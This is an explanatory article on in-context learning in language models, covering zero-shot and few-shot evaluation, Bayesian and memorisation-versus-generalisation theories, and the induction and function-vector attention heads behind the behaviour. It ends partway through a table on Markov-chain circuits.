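# Predicting and checking what large pretrained models can do in context

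## What is in-context learning, and what do zero-shot and few-shot scores measure?

In-context learning means doing a task better because of what the prompt contains, with no change to the model. Suppose a user types three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word. A large language model will usually continue with the French for the fourth word, though its developers may never have set translation as a training task. Because the model hasn't changed, the examples have no effect on a new prompt that doesn't include them.

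A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers don't write rules into it for tasks such as translation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that these models learn tasks from data, whereas ordinary software follows hand-written instructions. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model on a vast body of text and keep adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The text needs no labels because each next token serves as the answer for the text before it.

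The usual measure of success at this is the loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a loss of about 2.3. Lowering the loss takes training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, which is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Of the six operations per parameter per token, two are the multiplication and addition used to process the token, and the other four are used to compute how to adjust the weights.

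Most of these networks are transformers, and the most important part of a transformer for in-context learning is attention. At each position, attention compares the current token with the earlier ones in the context (all the text in view, including the prompt), gives each a weight, and mixes in information from those with the highest weights. This is how three translated words can affect what the model does with a fourth.

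A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into something like an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's check, as with mathematics and code.

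### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot

The vocabulary comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the base model GPT-3. They sorted prompts by the number of demonstrations, meaning worked examples of the task with the answer filled in. The same request looks like this in each form:

| Setting | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Translate English to French. cheese => |
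| One-shot | Translate English to French. milk => lait; cheese => |
| Few-shot | Translate English to French. milk => lait; bread => pain; apple => pomme; cheese => |

The right continuation is "fromage" every time. GPT-3 did every task with one fixed set of weights. Fine-tuning, the standard method until then, would instead train the model on thousands to hundreds of thousands of translated pairs, changing its weights to produce a new model specialised for translation.

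GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model (one that uses all its parameters on every token). It was trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the rule of six takes about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Its context held 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations of a typical task. For each test question, Brown and colleagues drew demonstrations at random, usually from the task's training set, and put them before the question. On multiple-choice tests, they usually compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the candidate answers and took the highest. On the other tests, GPT-3 wrote an answer, which they compared with a reference.

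| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: general knowledge, % correct | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA: conversation about a passage, F1 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage, % correct | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| QuAC: dialogue about a passage, F1 | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE-h: high-school English exams, % correct | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

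F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. The TriviaQA result is the most striking, because the previous best system was fine-tuned for question answering and could look things up in 21 million documents, while GPT-3 had only its weights and the prompt. The results on QuAC, RACE and ANLI show that GPT-3's ability was uneven. ANLI tests whether one statement follows from another, and guessing gets 33%. Few-shot GPT-3 reached 40.2% on one of ANLI's three rounds and stayed within four points of chance on the other two. Brown and colleagues also searched for test questions that had leaked into the training text and marked the scores they thought suspect.

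"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reports results for seven models smaller than GPT-3, down to 125 million parameters. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size and few-shot accuracy rose faster, so the advantage from demonstrations grew. The paper suggests that larger models are perhaps better at learning from context, but warns against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark.

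Demonstrations can raise a score by clarifying what kind of answer is expected. LAMBADA, whose passages are missing their last word, is a good example. Nothing in the zero-shot format indicates that exactly one word is missing, so a model also gives probability to longer continuations that are good English. Demonstrations with a blank and a one-word answer show that only one word is needed. Much of the ten-point rise probably comes from this clarification rather than from better understanding of the passages. A single demonstration was worse than none, and the fill-in format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points.

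Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from its prompt or recognises one from pretraining, and thought the answer might vary by task. Translation must come from pretraining, since three word pairs are not enough to learn French from. They thought the tasks most likely to be learned from the prompt were artificial puzzles, such as recovering "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 scored 8% on this puzzle with no demonstrations, 45% with one and 67% in the few-shot setting, but they could not rule out that the training data contained something similar.

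### How people use and test models in 2026

Most people now use post-trained models and tell them what they want. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* told developers that its reasoning models need different prompts from its ordinary GPT models. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison highlighted OpenAI's advice to try reasoning models without examples first. He found it interesting because providing examples was still the most powerful prompting tip he knew. By 2026 OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 recommended describing the expected outcome and starting with the smallest prompt that would work.

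Since GPT-3, developers have also built reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before they answer. Many models now also work as agents, using a layer of software around the model to search the web, run code and keep notes. In a test, that software and the instructions together are called the harness, which also sets how many attempts the model gets.

Demonstrations can now lower a model's score on mathematics. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Mathstral, a small model specialised for mathematics, on grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. It scored 83.8% on the bare problems, but at most 74.2% when the prompt included worked solutions from the benchmark. They attribute the drop to the examples pushing the model into a style and format other than its own, which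 distracts it from the problem. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, improved from 67.3% on the bare problems to about 80% with examples. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a similar split between recent and older models, and traced part of the benefit of examples to a scoring error. A common scoring script took the last number in the output as the answer and ignored the box where models without examples tended to put theirs. Once they had fixed the script, the recent models scored higher zero-shot than with examples.

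These are small models on school mathematics, though, and examples can still matter in other settings. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tests models on an unfamiliar puzzle in which fruit words mark places on a graph and the model must name the word two steps to the right. The instructions allowed no explanation, and replies were limited to 16 tokens. The three closed models gained substantially from demonstrations, and GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 of them.

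Base models still depend on demonstrations, and testers still supply them. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on a new base model, uses five for most tests. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base solved 38.1% of problems after one demonstration. In the zero-shot reasoning tests, which included the same benchmark, its scores stayed close to zero in every setting Yandex tried, and Yandex left the model out of the table. Those near-zero scores don't show that the model cannot program, though the demonstration may not explain the whole gap, because the sampling settings also differed.

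With post-trained models, "zero-shot" no longer names a fixed condition. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer and never show working. About a third of the replies ran long anyway, and long replies to mathematics questions often contained reasoning. So they added a stricter condition, in which they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off 16 tokens later. Adding five demonstrations with bare answers lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.67 points on average when they only requested a short answer, but raised it by 2.87 points when they forced one.

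The sign flips because, in the looser condition, the five demonstrations nearly stopped the models from writing out their working, and the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. As Ariel and colleagues note, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. A zero-shot score for one of those models includes whatever the reasoning contributes, so it is hardly comparable with GPT-3's 64.3% on TriviaQA.

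A zero-shot score measures how often a model, under a particular evaluation harness, works out the task from an instruction, does it correctly, and gives the answer in a format the scorer can read. A few-shot score measures the same thing, but the examples make the task and answer format easier to infer, and on some tasks the model also learns something from them. The difference between the two scores therefore does not isolate that learning.

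### Three questions about an ability

Engineers can test ordinary software against a specification, a list of what the program should do, but a pretrained model has no such list. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and researchers had to test it to learn that it could add three-digit numbers but did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Abilities that nobody thinks to test stay unknown until a user discovers them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

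Three questions about what models can do require different evidence. The first is what a future model will do, which has to be forecast from other models or smaller training runs. The second is what an existing model does on a given test. Anyone with access can find out by running the test, but the score applies only to that prompt, scorer and harness. The third is what the model could do with the best prompt, good tools, many attempts or fine-tuning. Using such methods to bring out a model's abilities is called elicitation, and a single test result doesn't show how much more ability further elicitation would reveal.

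A model's score with one prompt can be well below what it is able to do. Mathstral scored 74.2% on GSM8K with examples from the benchmark in its prompt, and 86.1% with no examples and the words "Let's think step by step". The first score correctly reports how it did with that prompt, but understates its ability by at least 11.9 points, since a better prompt than the second may exist. Psychologists have argued for decades about when it is sound to infer an ability from a score. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) applies that argument to language models, arguing that testers infer "reasoning" from a reasoning test and that the link between the two needs its own evidence.

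*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited the capability. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, in which changing the elicitation affected results on certain agent tasks much more than switching to another version of the model did. Someone who extrapolates from old scores to the next model is also assuming a particular testing setup, and on tasks like those the setup could matter more than the new model.

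## Why does training on plain text produce the ability to learn from a prompt?

Pretraining consists only of next-token prediction, with no deliberate practice at tasks with demonstrations. The next token depends heavily on the kind of document. After "Marie Curie was", a list of scientists by nationality might continue with "Polish", and a timeline with "born". A model that infers the kind of document from the earlier text will have a lower loss than one that doesn't, so training favours this ability. A prompt full of demonstrations is another kind of document, and the model identifies the task by picking up the pattern.

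### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) formalized this argument in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that every document has a hidden "concept" that governs how its tokens follow one another. In short online biographies, for example, a nationality and then an occupation usually follow the name. Suppose a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then stops after "Marie Curie was". Normal biographies don't jump from person to person, but the prompt still fits the biography concept better than most others, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

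Bayesian inference is the standard rule for weighing hypotheses like these. It starts from a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence, and multiplies that by how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence. Rescaled to add up to one, the results are called the posterior. With $\theta$ for the concept, the prediction is

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta$$

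which is an average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by the posterior. The inference is "implicit" because Xie and colleagues don't propose any particular algorithm inside the network. If the network's predictions match the pretraining text exactly, they must equal this average, however the network computes them.

Each demonstration shifts the weights. If a typical example is half as probable under a wrong concept as under the right one, ten examples cut the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of 1,024. The difficulty is that the jumps between examples are improbable under every concept, and might by accident favour a wrong one. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept $\theta^*$ still wins as the number of examples grows, provided that for every wrong concept $\theta$

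$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\;>\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side of the inequality adds up, over the $k$ tokens of one example, how far the two concepts' predictions differ on average. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the start of each example and from the delimiter, such as a line break, that separates it from the next. Longer examples help because they add only to the left side, and tokens in the question count as well as those in the answer. Concepts too similar to satisfy the inequality do little harm, because they predict nearly the same tokens.

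The proof needs strong assumptions. Documents must come from hidden Markov models, simple random processes that step between hidden states and emit a token from each. The delimiter can't be much more likely under a wrong concept than under the right one, and the network must fit its training data perfectly. The most restrictive assumption is that the prompt's concept occurred in pretraining.

To test whether real networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues trained small models on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept, when it contained every possible token transition at random, and when the prompts came from five new concepts. These models had learned only to recognise tasks from their training data.

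### Which properties of text favour it

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) got small models to handle material that was not in their training data. They trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence held eight images with their labels, then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could succeed either by memorising labels in its weights or by finding the same character earlier in the sequence. They then tested the model on new characters with randomly assigned labels, where only the second method works and guessing is right 50% of the time.

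Several properties of the training data pushed models towards using the context:

- Burstiness, meaning that items come in clusters. In a bursty sequence, the character in question appeared three times among the eight examples.
- Many rare classes. In-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800.
- Unstable meanings. It also improved when a character had several possible labels, fixed within a sequence but not between sequences.
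- Variation within a class, such as the same character drawn by 20 people.

Ordinary text has all of these properties. A minor politician's surname may appear ten times in one news article and hardly anywhere else, so a model has little chance to store anything about that person in its weights, but the article supplies plenty of information. Many words also change meaning from one document to another but keep the same meaning within each.

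In most of these experiments, models that used the context well were bad at remembering labels, and vice versa. Large language models do both. Chan and colleagues got both from one model by making some characters much more common than others, so that the frequency of the character ranked $x$ was proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0$, all characters were equally rare and the model relied on context alone, while a steep skew eliminated in-context learning. Near $\alpha = 1$, the model memorised the common characters and used the context for new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, though Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the training set-up.

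Architecture also affected the results, but in opposite directions in the two studies. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, never beat chance on the characters. On Xie and colleagues' artificial documents, they beat the transformers, scoring 95.8% against 84.7% for the largest transformer in one comparison. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs resemble the hidden Markov models that produced the data. A running summary is probably enough to tell five concepts apart, but the character task requires going back to one particular image for its label.

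### Memorizing and generalizing

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use a single theory to explain why one group's models failed on new tasks and the other's succeeded. They trained small transformers on a fixed collection of $D$ tasks, drawn at random from a much larger distribution, and varied $D$, which they call the task diversity, from 4 to 4,096. For each collection they worked out two ideal Bayesian predictors: a memorizing predictor, whose prior covers only the $D$ training tasks, and a generalizing predictor, whose prior covers the whole distribution.

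$$M(s_i\mid s_{<i})=\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{training tasks}}p(w\mid s_{<i})\,f_w(s_i\mid s_{<i})$$

$$G(s_i\mid s_{<i})=\int_{\text{all tasks}}p(w\mid s_{<i})\,f_w(s_i\mid s_{<i})\,dw$$

Here $s_{<i}$ is the sequence so far, $w$ is a task and $f_w$ is that task's prediction for the next item. The same pair of predictors exists in three quite different settings:

| Setting | A task | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
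|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | An urn with fixed proportions of each colour | Weighs up the training urns by how well they fit the balls so far | Counts the balls so far, adding one of each colour |
| Linear regression | A hidden rule that turns a list of numbers into one number, plus noise | Averages the training rules, weighted by fit | Fits a new rule to the examples (ridge regression) |
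| Classification | An item with a label of 0 or 1 | Matches the item to the training items, ignoring the context | Copies the label of the most similar items in the context |

An urn with two colours shows the difference (Wurgaft and colleagues used 8 to 16). Suppose training used just two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and the prompt shows three red balls and one blue. The first urn produces that sequence with probability $0.9^3 \times 0.1 = 0.0729$ and the second with probability $0.1^3 \times 0.9 = 0.0009$. If the urns were equally common in training, the posterior for the first is $0.0729/0.0738$, or about 0.988. The memorizing predictor therefore gives red a probability of

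$$0.988\times0.9+0.012\times0.1\approx0.89$$

The generalizing predictor starts from a uniform prior, under which every proportion of red is equally likely. Its answer is the count of red plus one, divided by the total count plus the number of colours, which gives $(3+1)/(4+2) = 4/6$, or about 0.67.

If the balls come from the 90% urn, memorizing is better: its expected loss on the next ball is 0.33, compared with 0.47 for generalizing. If they instead come from a new urn with 60% red, then after 60 red balls and 40 blue, the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 0.90, because it allows for only two urns and the 90% urn fits far better. The generalizing predictor gives 61/102, or 0.598. Even the generalizing predictor can be far off on a short prompt, because four balls give little information about an unfamiliar urn. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) makes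 the general point that uncertainty about the prompt's task limits performance at test time, and that pretraining alone does not determine that performance.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared each transformer's outputs with those of both predictors throughout training. Transformers trained on few tasks soon behaved like the memorizing predictor, while those trained on many behaved like the generalizing one and handled new tasks well. This fits the earlier disagreement, since Xie and colleagues trained on five concepts and Chan and colleagues on up to 12,800 characters.

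At intermediate task diversity, the transformers first generalized and then lost the ability, a pattern researchers call transient generalization. With 64 regression tasks, for example, the outputs moved towards the generalizing predictor and then away from it, so further training made the model worse on new tasks. Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning fade in some of their runs.

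### Loss against complexity

Memorizing nearly always gives a lower loss on the training tasks, so it's odd that a network would learn to generalize at all, and odder that it would do so first. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat training itself as Bayesian inference, with the two predictors as the hypotheses. The prior favours whichever predictor is simpler, and the training data gradually favour whichever has the lower loss. After $N$ training steps, the log odds of memorizing over generalizing are

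$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G-L_M)\;-\;\ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

$L_G$ and $L_M$ are the two predictors' average losses on the training tasks. $K_G$ and $K_M$ measure their complexity as the length of the shortest program that implements each one. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for each predictor with four standard compressors and took the smallest file. The memorizing predictor has to store every training task, so its file grows with $D$, while the generalizing predictor's doesn't.

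The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting. $\alpha$ allows for the fact that networks make less and less of each further training step, $\beta$ sets how heavily complexity counts, and $\gamma$ scales the evidence from the data. The predicted output is then a blend of the two predictors:

$$h=\sigma(\eta)\,M+(1-\sigma(\eta))\,G,\qquad \sigma(\eta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

Early in training, $N$ is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network uses the generalizing predictor. As $N$ grows, the loss term matters more, and the network shifts to the memorizing predictor. Increasing the number of tasks $D$ makes the memorizing predictor more complex, so the shift happens later. According to the formula, this delay grows faster than $D$.

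The formula fits the transformers' outputs very well. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on 72 grids of training length against task diversity, each covering 11 training runs, and held back a fifth of each grid from the fitting. On linear regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the outputs. For the urns the mean rank correlation was 0.97, and for classification the mean agreement was 0.92. The method needed the models' outputs for fitting and full knowledge of the tasks, but not access to the weights.

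The formula doesn't apply to the very start of training. In three of the classification conditions, it worked only after Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five. With a constant learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment), models often stopped short of full memorization. Gradually lowering the rate sometimes fixed this, but in one case success depended on how many warm-up steps came first. The researchers tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks, not on the new tasks that make generalization useful.

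Networks with wider internal layers had a lower complexity penalty, so they memorized more at the same task diversity. This prediction may matter for larger models.

Researchers still dispute whether enough diversity can make generalization permanent. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ Markov chains, where each state depends only on the one before. They found that below a first threshold of $K$, the network memorized without ever generalizing fully. Above it, the network generalized for a period that grew roughly as $1/(K_2^*-K)^2$ as $K$ approached a second threshold, $K_2^*$. They hypothesize that beyond $K_2^*$ the network generalizes indefinitely, because it can't reliably store and retrieve any of the chains.

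Wurgaft and colleagues suspect that memorization eventually replaces generalization at every level of task diversity they tried. Even with 512 regression tasks, their transformer moved closer to both the memorizing and the generalizing predictor over 100,000 steps, and apparently faster to the memorizing one. But under their formula, the time until memorization takes over can approach infinity when there are so many tasks that the two predictors give almost the same answers. Gibson and colleagues have a better argument for a permanent limit on memorization, because a network of fixed size can store only a limited amount, though a finite training run can't prove that the limit is permanent.

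### How far this carries to natural text

Wurgaft and colleagues could write down both predictors because they had made the tasks themselves. Nobody can list the tasks in a web-scale corpus, or say where one task ends and the next begins. $D$, $K_M$ and the memorizing predictor are therefore undefined for a model such as GPT-3, and the formula can't be used to forecast what it will do. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) observes that test tasks can't be completely unrelated to the pretraining tasks, and says there has been too little research on how to choose pretraining tasks for real-world use.

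It is easier to check whether a language model updates as a Bayesian would. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models often started with a biased prior but then broadly followed Bayes' rule. Most of their errors came from the prior rather than the updating. The flips also influenced the models' predictions more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias in the prompt did.

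However, *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a finding by Falck, Wang and Holmes that language models violate the martingale property. When the order of observations carries no information, this property requires a Bayesian's prediction to equal the average of what it will be after the next observation. The generalizing predictor in the urn example satisfies it. That predictor now gives red a probability of 4/6, and after one more ball it will give red either 5/7 (if the ball is red) or 4/7 (if blue), which average to 4/6 when weighted by their probabilities. A model that violates the property isn't strictly Bayesian, although it could still follow Bayes' rule roughly, as Gupta and colleagues found. Wurgaft and colleagues think the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025)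 applies that approach to large language models, using one Bayesian account for both prompting and direct changes to a model's internal state.

Another approach to the gap is to ask whether natural text is needed at all. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 150 billion bytes of output from small random programs. Every sequence came from a new program, so memorizing sequences would not have helped. They then froze the model's weights and gave it Wikipedia text in six languages. Its loss fell from 8 bits per byte, which is pure guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes of context. It also compressed source code, DNA and music better than the standard compressors they tried. Evidently a generalizing predictor with a broad enough prior can cope with real language. However, few prompts are a million bytes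 long, and Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose their training settings by how well the model transferred to natural language.

Natural text is a better use of compute than synthetic data for training a language model. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested whether it helps to train on synthetic data first. This sometimes helped when natural text was scarce and the synthetic phase added compute, but it never beat spending the same compute on natural text. Training on only 100 million tokens of natural text, repeated several times, beat every synthetic curriculum.

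Coherent documents aren't always enough either. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on artificial encyclopedia entries, each giving different kinds of facts about a single subject. The model learned the facts but scored close to zero on prompts of the form "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,", where it had to infer from the pairs that the answer should be a country. After fine-tuning on such pairs for half of the subjects, it could answer these prompts for the other half. Because each entry covered only one subject, pretraining never rewarded giving the same kind of fact about several subjects in a row. The web is full of tables and lists that do reward this, which is probably why base models can answer such prompts without fine-tuning.

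*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on real pretraining. Its prompts define endings for made-up words: "big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". Given the example that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um", a model has to convert "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings from the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one and three fell in between. Size didn't explain the split, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions.

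Yang and colleagues also tested checkpoints saved throughout the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. At first, the closest example had the most influence on the model's answer. Somewhere between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens, the word "many" in the question became more influential. The model did not beat chance on a four-way choice until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could not write the right form unaided until about 3.6 trillion. As in the loss-complexity trade-off, a crude strategy came first and a better-fitting one replaced it. But here the later strategy generalized, whereas in the urns the earlier one did. Long training therefore need not erode in-context learning, and this ability required it.

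They then continued training a smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B, to find out what kind of text was responsible. Training on a billion more tokens of natural passages that define a term and later use it made no difference, and the closest example still determined the answer. When the model was trained on synthetic documents that defined endings and then asked for them, its answers came to depend on the question instead, and it began to produce the missing forms.

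## What happens inside the model when it reads examples?

Pretraining rewards a model for using its context, but this doesn't explain what the network computes when it does so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out these computations from a model's weights and internal activity. Most of their work on in-context learning concerns attention heads. Each attention layer in a transformer contains several heads, and each head computes attention with its own weights.

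Every position in the text has a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out representing the token there. Each layer adds information to it. From these vectors, a head computes a query for the current position $i$, and a key and a value for every position up to that point. Leaving out a scaling constant, the attention from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$a_{i\to j}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m}}$$

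where $q_i$ is the query and $k_j$ is a key. The head averages the values using these weights, so positions whose keys match the query count most, and adds the result to the vector at position $i$.

### The induction circuit

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. With A for "Mrs" and B for "Dursley", the sequence is A B ... A, and B is a good guess for the next token. Two heads in different layers can produce this guess:

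1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. At B, it adds a record that the preceding token was A.
2. In a later layer, an induction head forms its query from the current token, which is the second A. Its keys come from the records of preceding tokens, so the best match is at B.
3. The induction head copies the identity of B to the current position, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

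The circuit works for any A and B, even if they never appeared together in training, because it compares tokens instead of looking up a stored pair. It normally needs two layers, because the vector at B contains no information about A until an attention head copies it there.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*) proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens, account for most in-context learning in large models. They followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability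 at the 500th position as at the 50th.

Induction heads formed during the same period of training, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues changed some models so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, which does the job of the previous-token head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models developed it earlier. The researchers also used ablation, switching off parts of trained networks to see what got worse. In small attention-only models, almost all of the loss gap came from induction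 heads.

They ran no ablations on their largest models and called the evidence for those models correlational. They noted that some other change, such as a general ability to combine heads across layers, could have produced both the induction heads and the larger gap. The mechanism might also have changed later in training while the gap stayed the same.

### Function vector heads

Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late". That word isn't in the prompt, so the model can't copy it. In 2023 and 2024, two research groups found that certain attention heads output a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. When the researchers added this vector to a model's internal state, the model did the task even when the prompt contained no useful demonstrations.

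Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. A head's induction score is the average share of its attention during the repeat that goes to the token that followed the current token the first time.

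The function vector score takes more steps. They ran the model on prompts with ten demonstrations of a task and recorded the head's average output, $\bar a$. They then shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and substituted $\bar a$ for the head's output. The score is the resulting improvement in the model's prediction of the correct answer $y$:

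$$S_{FV}=f(\text{shuffled prompt}\mid a:=\bar a)[y]-f(\text{shuffled prompt})[y]$$

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score, which is about 20 heads each in a model with 1,024. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. The scores were correlated, though. In most models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads. Removing a large share of heads, starting with those with the highest induction scores, will therefore also remove many function vector heads.

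They dealt with this by leaving the top function vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and vice versa, a method called ablation with exclusion. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average across tasks. They then measured accuracy on 19 tasks they had not used to find the heads.

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Loss gap between early and late tokens |
|---|---|---|
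| Induction heads, keeping the top function vector heads | Falls about as much as after removing random heads, in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger effect, in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function vector heads, keeping the top induction heads | Falls substantially, and the difference from induction heads grows with model size | Smaller effect, though the difference narrows with model size |

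When heads that belonged to both groups were not excluded, removing induction heads seemed to reduce few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. Removing the shared heads apparently caused most of that drop. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two types had similar effects, so model size also helps explain why researchers working on small networks reached a different conclusion.

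The two papers disagree mainly because they measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured the loss gap, which they preferred because it was more general and didn't depend on a choice of tasks. A long passage repeats many names and phrases, so a model that copies well will predict the passage's later tokens better, even if it can't infer from three examples that it should give the opposite of a word. Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy, which reflects the kind of in-context learning that matters to someone writing demonstrations into a prompt.

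Researchers also tracked the heads through the training of the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined, while no head changed in the other direction. The researchers suspect that induction heads help models develop the more complex function vector heads. However, some function vector heads never behaved like induction heads, and the researchers did not test whether function vector heads would still form if induction heads were prevented from forming.

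Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same division in three models with up to 3 billion parameters. One was a standard transformer, one had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one looped through a shared block of layers twice. In all three, removing function vector heads damaged few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the loss gap. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the heads, losing induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. So how much a type of head matters depends partly on how the model is built.

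### Other circuits for other tasks

Small networks allow a much more complete analysis. Gibson and colleagues, whose two-layer transformers learned to predict Markov chains, isolated a separate circuit for each of four strategies. The strategies differ in whether the network memorizes its training chains or generalizes to new ones, and in which statistics it takes from the sequence:

| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which state follows which |
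|---|---|---|
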